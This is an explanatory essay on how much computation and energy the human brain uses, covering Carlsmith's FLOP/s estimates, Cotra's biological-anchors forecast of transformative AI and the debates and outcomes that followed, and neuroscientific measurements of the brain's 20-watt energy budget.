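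Carlsmith argues that what happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can leave out everything else, so it doesn't have to include every molecule.

Most of the signals that neuroscientists study are the electrical pulses that neurons send through synapses. In the simplest models, a pulse that arrives at a synapse adds a certain amount, the strength of that synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron, which fires if the total gets high enough. The addition takes one FLOP. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and each passes on one pulse a second, then the estimate is:

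10¹⁵ synapses × 1 pulse per second × 1 FLOP per pulse = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Carlsmith considers 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 pulses a second plausible. He allows 1 FLOP per pulse, or up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated. The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also estimates the computation needed to determine whether neurons fire. He allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A million would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents across a neuron's membrane in detail, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because it works more slowly than signalling, though this is one of his larger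 uncertainties. He doesn't deny that the brain's other signals, including some that don't pass between neurons, matter, but he expects them to add little to the total because most are slower, rarer or less precise than pulses.

Neuroscientists have roughly measured the number of synapses and the firing rate, but nobody has measured the number of FLOP per pulse. Estimates of it depend on a judgement about how simple a model can be and still work. Scientists can't check that judgement because they lack the tools to reliably record how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal behaves normally.

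In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra said the usual objection is that an organ as impressive and mysterious as the brain must do much more computation than this, in places that nobody has properly appreciated. Some versions are quite specific. The exact timing of pulses might matter, or neurons might do a lot of processing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. One research group trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and a brain's worth of such networks might need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

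The figure of 10¹³ may also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to do the same work as their neighbours, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. The same accounting would overstate the power of a computer. A single FLOP requires many transistors to switch, so counting each switch as an operation would credit the chip with far more FLOP/s than it can deliver. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

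### Other ways to get a number, and what the numbers mean

Moravec used the functional method, which takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex, which interprets what we see. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If classifying images were all it did, matching the whole brain would take only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and the network makes mistakes that people don't. Adjusting for these differences requires guessing how much of the cortex's work the network does. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that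 his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low.

Carlsmith's limit method starts from the brain's power supply of 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, called the Landauer limit, so this supply limits the number of erasures per second. If each FLOP requires at least one erasure, it also caps the brain's FLOP/s. The communication method would infer the brain's computing power from how fast its parts exchange information. Carlsmith mentions it mainly in the hope that others will work on it.

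He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

An amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and knows of only one existing bridge. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer. The brain is like the existing bridge, and nobody has worked out the theoretical minimum for a mind. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it has no definite equivalent in bricks, and Carlsmith thinks the brain likewise has no definite equivalent in FLOP/s.

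Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. Some were sympathetic to the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and others were more sceptical. Most of those with an opinion doubted that the less familiar kinds of signal do the bulk of the brain's information processing. Several, though not all, were quite confident that the brain cannot exceed the limit set by physics. Carlsmith warns that the group was not a representative sample, and that his way of finding experts probably favoured people who think the brain needs relatively few FLOP/s. Any bias that their opinions introduced into his estimate is therefore probably downwards.

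At the time, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could do 10¹⁵. Fugaku, a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith's best guess was right, many companies could already afford enough arithmetic to match a brain. But ten chips still might not have been able to run one, because a computer also has to store the strength of every synapse and move the data around quickly enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, so his program had to recreate the wiring at every step. Somebody would also have had to create the software.

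### The lifetime anchor

Most AI systems are created by training, which takes far more computation than running them afterward. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec's method leaves out training because it estimates only the computation needed to run a mind that already exists.

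The lifetime anchor estimates the missing cost by treating childhood as the brain's training run. Cotra counted from birth to the age of 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds, so the calculation is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would put the lifetime anchor anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10²⁴ would have cost about $10 million. If the lifetime anchor was right, AGI was almost affordable. OpenAI had just used about a tenth of 10²⁴ FLOP on GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs but often became incoherent over longer passages.

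The obvious weakness of the lifetime anchor is that it counts the brain's learning but leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain. Evolution has already given a newborn's brain a structure suited to learning from the sights, sounds and people it will meet.

### How Cotra used it

Cotra included the lifetime anchor in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast transformative AI rather than AGI. She explained to Filan that "transformative" meant speeding up economic growth tenfold, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI system could qualify even if it had gaps in its abilities.

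She began with Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A transformative system might need only a tenth of this, because it would not have to do everything a brain does. On the other hand, things people design tend to be worse than things that evolve. For instance, an eye captures more detail than a camera and takes less energy to make, though a solar panel captures sunlight better than a leaf if you ignore what it takes to manufacture the panel. Weighing both considerations, she guessed that a transformative system built in 2020 would need about ten times the brain's computing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

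To estimate the cost of training it, she used six anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these median estimates and weights:

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide to the cost of training | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Trends in machine learning, extended to a network of roughly the brain's computing power | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
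| Genome | The same trends, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of them | All the anchors are much too low | No estimate | 10% |

The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour was an improvement. A gambler at a slot machine finds out within a second, but a company founder may wait years. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed her largest uncertainty.

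The table puts the lifetime anchor at 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure from simple multiplication. Most of the difference is probably a penalty for inferior design. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph notes that Cotra judged the machine learning of 2020 to be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. He is right, because the forecast needed an estimate of how good learning algorithms were in a particular year, which facts about kidneys cannot provide.

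Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because its estimate of the computation needed seemed too low. It implied a substantial chance that a training run on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, could have produced transformative AI. If so little computation were enough to build AI that valuable, somebody would probably have built it already.

She then estimated how quickly computation would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would spend more. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Although the lifetime anchor had little effect on these figures, they still depended heavily on the brain because the neural network anchors also used its FLOP/s.

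### Birds and aeroplanes

Other forecasters thought the lifetime anchor deserved to be taken more seriously. Kokotajlo defends it in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a January 2021 essay, through a debate between two characters. Shorty expects AI soon after engineers can afford to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs replies that brains are full of features that nobody understands or knows how to copy. Kokotajlo pairs each speech with one about flying machines that someone might have given in the late 1800s. In that version, Longs points out that birds flap their wings, that nobody knows how they soar long distances without flapping, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them.

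All of this was true of birds, and aeroplanes came soon afterwards anyway. Kokotajlo explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He thinks human brains would look no different. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, and a childhood ten times longer would make a child much more likely to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore favour clever circuits and instincts that achieved the same abilities with less brain and less experience. It would also favour motives that lead to reproduction, which add complexity without adding ability.

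The argument is easier to assess as a statement about probabilities. An observation is evidence that AI is hard to build only if it is more likely when AI is hard than when AI is easy. Kokotajlo's claim is that

P(complex, efficient brain | AI is easy) ≈ P(complex, efficient brain | AI is hard)

If so, the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence of how hard AI is. This seems right, because evolution would favour efficiency whether or not a cruder design would have worked. By the same reasoning, the brain's efficiency also doesn't show that AI is easy. The thought experiment assumes that a crude design exists, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

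Kokotajlo guessed that the important quantity for early aircraft was an engine's power divided by its weight, and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines. The ratio had improved steadily for decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle, with the Wright brothers' engine close to that level. Human muscle produces at best about a tenth as much power for its weight, so inventors who tried to fly by flapping or pedalling had little chance. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' skill explains why they were first, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which powered flight was achieved.

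The data have gaps. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, the figure for birds comes from one species, and the only weight available for many steam engines was that of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo argues that these gaps don't change the overall picture. The greater problem is that flight is only one case. He himself calls it weak evidence and would like someone to study other technologies that have an equivalent in nature.

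Astral Codex Ten invents a case in which this kind of comparison fails. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that can travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he works out when ships will be as large as the Moon. With some fudging, the trend in shipbuilding gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Cotra and the scientist both compare a technology with a natural object by a quantity that is easy to measure, but the scientist's quantity has nothing to do with spaceflight. Computation is a far more sensible choice than ship size, because more of it has reliably made neural networks better. But while physics explains why a flying machine needs a powerful, light engine, nobody has an equation that shows how much computation a mind requires.

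Kokotajlo says that anyone who objects that AI lacks some property of the brain has to show both that transformative AI probably needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computation. A similar objection to aeroplanes based on birds' energy efficiency would have failed the first test, since aeroplanes work well despite burning far more energy than birds. One based on birds' control in the air would have failed the second, because aeroplanes needed control but inventors soon worked out how to provide it. He thinks the brain's ability to learn from little data could be the basis of a good objection to AI arriving early, although the version he sketches did not persuade him.

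### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach of forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power. He observed that nobody predicts AGI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to set a date. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it. Evolution, a growing child and an engineer with a new idea all use computation differently, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount another will need.

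Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but none of the other two. Cotra tried to account for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this assumption didn't fit the past. It implied that a programmer using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. He thought no realistic amount would have been enough.

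Astral Codex Ten collects several replies. Mark Xu suggested that more computation improves each algorithm within a certain range, then helps little beyond it. New algorithms matter largely because they can make use of more computation. Paul Christiano estimated that with modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship while spending 50 times less on computing than the winner did. With modern hardware instead, it could have spent more than a thousand times less. But the algorithms of 1995 could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic hardware. Hardware therefore mattered more for things people could already do, but doing anything new required new ideas. People cannot yet build AGI, so this favours Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman answered that researchers usually find the ideas once they have the computing power to experiment with them.

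Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, responded to the point about watts by saying that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had started to behave like an insect at roughly an insect's power, and had learned to see and recognise speech as its power use approached a brain's. Computation, unlike power, had roughly this record. This is a good answer to the charge that comparing computation is as useless as comparing watts, but it relies on the history of AI and uses the brain only as a reference point.

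In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky also argues that Yudkowsky mistook the purpose of Cotra's report. He says Cotra claimed that once engineers could afford to train one gigantic network in the way she described, somebody would probably build transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, not that they would necessarily use that route. On this reading, the anchors give a rough latest date for transformative AI. Yudkowsky had already objected that the gigantic network might not work, however much was spent on it. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond the original's level, whereas Karnofsky thought something fairly similar to it was a strong contender for transformative AI.

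They also disagreed about how well past forecasts had done. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI 30 years away, and Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away. Karnofsky replied that if transformative AI did arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, people who had said "a few decades" in the 1980s had done well, and that Moravec looked impressive next to the many people who had ignored the possibility.

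### What happened next

In 2022, Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a language model called PaLM, according to Epoch AI. That passed the simple version of the lifetime anchor, a human lifetime's worth of computation. PaLM could explain jokes and solve many school-level maths problems, which few people had expected so soon. But it was much less capable than a human adult. It worked only with text, learned nothing lasting from its conversations and could not have done most office jobs.

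This counts against the prediction that AGI would arrive as soon as a training run reached 10²⁴ FLOP. It is a less clear test of Kokotajlo's version, which requires a network the size of a brain. The brain has roughly 200 to 2,000 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters (540 billion). Google reached 10²⁴ FLOP by training this smaller network on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague in his essay, so it is hard to say whether his milestone has passed.

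Training runs have grown since then. AI companies rarely publish the totals, but Alexander's February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computation in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, six years at that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. This is only a projection, but if it is roughly right, a leading company now trains a model with about 200 human lifetimes of computation if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about two if it performs 10¹⁷.

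Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer FLOPs, so forecasters also track effective compute, which multiplies the amount of compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Alexander, a review by John Crox found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

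Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but their efficiency tripled every year. She had relied mainly on a study of how fast the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen. By 2020 that was an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast she had researched least.

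At the faster rate, effective compute would have passed even her adjusted lifetime anchor (10²⁸ FLOP by 2020 standards) in about 2025. That year's models could write working software and discuss almost any subject, but they were not AGI and had not transformed the economy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI was moving through tasks that take hours and was close to those that take a day. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither version of the lifetime anchor marked the arrival of AGI, but both came closer than the sceptics of 2020 would have guessed.

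Whether this vindicates Cotra is disputed. Alexander thinks she was right about the hardest question, whether more computation would keep producing better AI, and that one bad parameter made her date wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander adds that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days would have given almost the same forecast.

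*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects that defence. It compares Cotra to an economist who allows for the return of Christ at one end of a growth forecast and the arrival of helpful aliens at the other. The two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to the neural network anchors, which extended real trends, but it is reasonable for the evolution anchor, because most of the computation that anchor counts was done by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how human intelligence arose.

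Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive well before 2050, and he now looks closer to the truth on timing than Cotra. His reasons have held up less well. GPT-type models did not stall just beyond GPT-3, and Alexander argues that no new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026. The LessWrong reply disagrees, pointing out that much of the recent progress came from letting models do more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's forecast left out. That changed how AI uses computation, but companies did it by adding to the existing approach rather than abandoning it.

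Forecasters still use much of Cotra's framework, but some of the most prominent have dropped the brain from it. Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has praised her model, according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, but replaced the anchors with his own estimates of how much computation AGI needs. His group also looks at the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guesses that AI will begin to speed up its own development in earnest when it can handle projects that take people a few weeks to a few months. Forecasters can test that guess by giving AI longer and longer tasks, without estimating how many FLOP/s a brain performs.

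## What do the brain's 20 watts pay for?

Physiologists have been measuring the brain's energy use since the 1940s, but nobody can measure how many FLOP/s it performs. The 20-watt figure is therefore much better founded than any estimate of the brain's computing power. It is harder to say what the brain does with that energy, and every comparison with a machine depends on the answer.

### Where the figure comes from

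The brain stores very little fuel, so it burns glucose about as fast as the blood delivers it. In the 1940s the American physiologists Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt worked out how to measure this rate in a living person. Volunteers breathed a little nitrous oxide while the researchers sampled blood entering the brain and leaving through the jugular vein. The faster the gas levels in the two samples converged, the more blood was flowing. The researchers multiplied the flow by the oxygen each millilitre of blood lost in the brain to get the brain's oxygen use. For a resting young adult this is about 49 millilitres a minute, a fifth of the roughly 250 that the whole body uses.

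Burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen, so 49 millilitres a minute comes to about 17 watts. Estimates based on glucose uptake are higher. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for young adults, which would release about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. The two figures differ because the brain takes up slightly more glucose than it burns. Some of the extra leaves as lactate, and some is used to build other molecules.

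Most of the other published values are calculated by taking a fifth of the body's power. The web page *Power of a Human Brain* starts from a 100-watt adult and gets 20 watts. But 100 watts is high for someone at rest. More typical figures are 84 watts for a man and 65 for a woman, which give 17 and 13 watts for the brain. The paper *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 watts, and the review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25.

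The shortcut probably gives too low a figure for small people, because brains vary in size less than bodies do. The brain's share of the body's energy also changes with age and is nearer half in young children. Twelve watts could also be a reasonable figure for the cerebral cortex alone, the folded outer part of the brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* puts the cortex at 249 kilocalories a day, which is 12 watts. For an average adult's whole brain, 17 to 20 watts is the best-supported range, and the remaining disagreement is much too small to decide any argument about AI.

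### How a neuron spends energy

A neuron works like a rechargeable battery. It keeps sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) scarce inside the cell and potassium ions plentiful, which leaves the inside at a slightly negative voltage. When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and sodium rushes in, then potassium flows out. The stored difference in concentrations powers this electrical pulse, or spike, so the neuron needs no new fuel until afterwards, when pumps in the membrane push the ions back. Each pump cycle moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and uses one molecule of ATP, the chemical that cells make from glucose to carry energy.

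A spike that reaches a synapse releases a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron. More sodium enters through them, and that neuron has to pump it out too. Ions also leak through the membrane of a silent neuron, so it still has to run its pumps to stay charged.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up these costs for rodents. They took the sizes of cells and the flows of ions from published experiments and converted each flow into ATP. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' bodies and most of their synapses. Spikes turned out to be the largest item, but the calculation relied on an old measurement from the giant nerve fibre of a squid, in which four times as much sodium entered as a spike strictly needed. Later experiments found that spikes in the mammalian cortex let in only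 about 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the sums:

| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Staying charged at rest | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling chemical signals | about 6% | 9% |

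The total may change again. According to the recent review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the budgets may underestimate the energy synapses use to recycle the tiny packets that hold their chemicals.

The table leaves out housekeeping, which keeps cells alive and in repair. Howarth and colleagues report estimates of its share of total energy use that range from a quarter in rodent grey matter to half in the whole brain. Researchers long knew little about where that energy went. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main kinds of internal scaffolding accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%. Making proteins accounted for little. Young brains are still growing, so an adult's figures could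 be quite different.

White matter, the long-distance cabling between brain regions, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling, compared with about 70% for grey matter, according to the review *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). Most of white matter's remaining energy goes to keeping the cables charged and in repair, so that they are ready to carry signals.

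### Almost every neuron has to stay quiet

Lennie used the rodent energy budget to estimate how often human neurons can fire with the energy available. Human neurons are larger and have more synapses, so each spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Lennie took the cortex's total energy use, subtracted the energy needed for housekeeping and for keeping neurons charged, and divided the rest by the energy per spike and the number of neurons. This gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron, or about one every six seconds.

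Active neurons can fire far faster than that. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the energy budget allows only one cortical neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. The visual cortex gets more than its share of energy when there is a lot to see, but Lennie estimated that even there only between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons could be active at once. If neurons across the whole cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second each, the cortex would use more energy than the entire brain normally does, and at 13 spikes per second it would use more than the entire body.

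Lennie kept the earlier assumption of a squid-like spike, which uses too much energy. Correcting for that raises the average only to a little over 0.2 spikes per second, by the same arithmetic. When Lennie changed every doubtful assumption in the direction that lowers the energy per spike, the average came to 0.94. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which fits the energy supply, but a much higher rate would not.

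It also means that the brain uses little power partly because it activates only a small fraction of its synapses at a time. An engineer could copy that strategy without copying neurons, but a machine that used all its parameters at every step would lose the energy saving.

Lennie's human budget differs from the rodent ones. Spikes and their effects take only about 13% of the cortex's energy, keeping cells charged takes 38%, and nearly all the rest goes to work unrelated to signalling. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, in *The restless brain* (2015), cites assessments that put spike-driven signalling at 60 to 80% of the brain's energy use, but he advises caution about how researchers reach that figure. Scientists have measured the brain's total energy use well, but they are much less sure how it divides, because estimates of the division depend on models of cells.

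### Is a tenth of a watt the real price of computing?

Engineers who use the brain as a benchmark usually care about computation, not cell repair. William Levy and Victoria Calvert tried to separate the two. They treat each neuron as estimating something about the world or another part of the brain. The neuron combines the signals it receives as evidence and expresses its estimate in the time between its spikes. They define computation as combining the signals and communication as sending the result to other neurons.

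*Brain Power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on their work, gives an example of each. The optic nerve communicates when it carries signals from the eye to the brain without changing them. A neuron in the visual cortex computes when it combines many such signals to detect a horizontal bar. The energy counted as computation is used to pump out the ions that flow in while a neuron combines its inputs. The energy counted as communication is used for spikes, the upkeep of the fibres that carry them, and recycling at synapses. Growing and altering synapses is counted separately and uses 27% of the cortex's power, which Balasubramanian suggests mostly supports continued learning.

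In their first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, a ratio of 35. They published that ratio in *PNAS* in 2021. These figures measure power supplied by ATP. Cells lose roughly half of glucose's energy as heat when they make ATP, so 0.1 watts of computation requires about 0.2 watts of glucose.

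The benchmark depends heavily on the definition. An engineer who wants to match the whole brain has 20 watts, while one who wants to match only the cortex's computation has 0.1 watts, which is 200 times less. Both targets are accurate about the brain, but the second is a strange one for a whole computer. Without signals from each other, neurons would have no inputs to combine, so the 0.1 watts could do nothing useful without the 3.5 watts spent on communication. Computers also use energy to move data, and a fair comparison has to count that energy on both sides or on neither.

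There is also reason to doubt the factor of 35. The estimate halved between drafts, and it is hard to reconcile with other energy budgets. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy in rat cortex to currents in the receiving neuron. Levy and Calvert count the energy used to combine inputs as computation, yet they estimate that computation uses only about 3% of the energy for computation and communication together. The difference between rats and people doesn't seem to explain this, since those currents are also the largest part of the energy used per spike in Lennie's human budget. The qualitative conclusion that the cortex uses more energy to move information than to transform it seems more reliable than the exact ratio.

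Definitions matter even more when people compare the brain's energy use with the minimum that physics allows. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) found that a neuron uses over 100 million times the minimum if all its energy use is counted, but that one aspect of its computation comes close to the minimum if communication is excluded. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a different model and a figure of about 3 watts for computing and communication together, and calculates that the brain is 79% efficient.

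### Hard thinking costs very little extra

In 1955 Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and colleagues measured the brain's oxygen use while volunteers did mental arithmetic, and detected no increase. Modern scanners can detect smaller changes, and Jamadar and colleagues conclude that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during effortful, goal-directed thinking than at rest.

The increase can be much larger in a single region. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering pattern, according to Lennie. But as the regions used for a task become more active, others become less active, and the brain's total energy use hardly changes. Researchers still disagree about whether mental effort uses a meaningful amount of extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, a 2024 review, contrasts studies that find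 no change in blood glucose with scans and animal experiments that find local increases in glucose use. Both findings can be right, because a local increase may be too small to affect the supply in the blood.

Five per cent of 20 watts is one watt, so an hour of hard thought uses about 3,600 extra joules, roughly the energy in a fifth of a gram of sugar.

A resting brain still consolidates memories, among other things, and Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that its background activity keeps neurons close to the point of firing. A much quieter brain would save energy but respond slowly. On this account, the brain uses a lot of energy to stay ready and very little extra to act. The evidence for this explanation comes largely from models, unlike the 5% figure, which was measured.

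This makes it difficult to say how much energy a thought uses. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on a crossword. Her brain uses about 12,000 joules in that time, but only about 600 more than if she had stared out of the window. The 12,000 joules include energy for unrelated functions such as breathing and hearing, while the 600 leave out the energy that keeps her brain running, which she also needs to solve the crossword. The same choice affects Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per spoken word. If speaking is like other tasks and adds about 5%, it uses around 0.3 extra joules per word.

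Olin-Ammentorp is right that a brain can't switch off its other functions, and this is a good reason to use the full 20 watts when calculating the energy a person needs to do a task. But then it is odd to leave out the hours when the person isn't working. Someone who works eight hours a day needs a brain for all 24, so each hour of work takes 60 watt-hours of brain energy, three times what the usual calculation gives. The extra energy the brain uses during a task is a better estimate of how much would be saved if the person did not do it, but neither figure is the energy that intelligence requires.

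### Hungry mice see less precisely

The brain's energy use can vary even for a single task. In 2022, Zahid Padamsey, Nathalie Rochefort and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in the visual cortex of male mice that had lost about 15% of their body weight on restricted food. They reported in *Neuron* that the currents entering at synapses had become weaker, which cut the ATP that the neurons used for them by 29%.

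These neurons fired about as often as before despite their weaker inputs. Their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold, and they responded more strongly to the current they received, which made up for the weaker inputs. But these changes also made it easier for random fluctuations to trigger firing. Neurons that normally respond to lines at one particular angle began to respond to a range of angles about 32% wider, and the mice became worse at telling similar angles apart.

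Fat cells release less of the hormone leptin when an animal loses weight. When the team gave the hungry mice leptin, their neurons became precise again, so the loss of precision was not simply damage from starvation. The brain seems to adjust how much energy it uses for precision according to the body's reserves. The same group later found that female mice on restricted food kept both their energy use and their precision, and no one has shown that human reasoning uses less energy and becomes less accurate in the same way. But in these male mice, well-fed neurons used energy to be more precise than the animal needed to get by. If human brains do something similar, 20 watts is what a brain uses when the body is well fed, and it could work on less.

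### What the price includes

By Lennie's figures, the neocortex, the part of the cortex most closely associated with reasoning and language, uses 44% of the brain's glucose. More than half of the 20 watts therefore goes to other regions, including those that control breathing and coordinate movement. Much of the neocortex's share goes to sight, hearing and touch, in addition to basic cell maintenance.

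Nor does intelligence seem to require extra energy per neuron. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that a macaque's cortex, with 1.7 billion neurons, uses 26 kilocalories a day, about a tenth of what a human cortex uses with 16 billion. Energy use follows the number of neurons, but a macaque does not have a tenth of a human's mathematical ability, and a person who learns calculus does not need more food afterward.

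The brain uses its 20 watts to stay alive and ready to sense, move and respond. The same power supports general intelligence, but neuroscientists have not found any part of it that is used for general intelligence alone. A machine with no cells to repair and no body to control might need less power, or it might need far more because its components are less efficient, and we can't determine which from the brain's energy use.

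## Does AI still use more energy than a brain for the same work?

People who answer yes often compare the brain's 20 watts with a very large figure for AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research agenda that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, contrast it with the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a leading language model. These figures can't be compared directly, because watts measure the rate of energy use and gigawatt-hours measure the total. Fifty gigawatt-hours would run one brain for about 285,000 years. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, repeat the common claim that the brain is "orders of magnitude more efficient", but also argue that such comparisons mean little unless people state exactly which energy they are counting.

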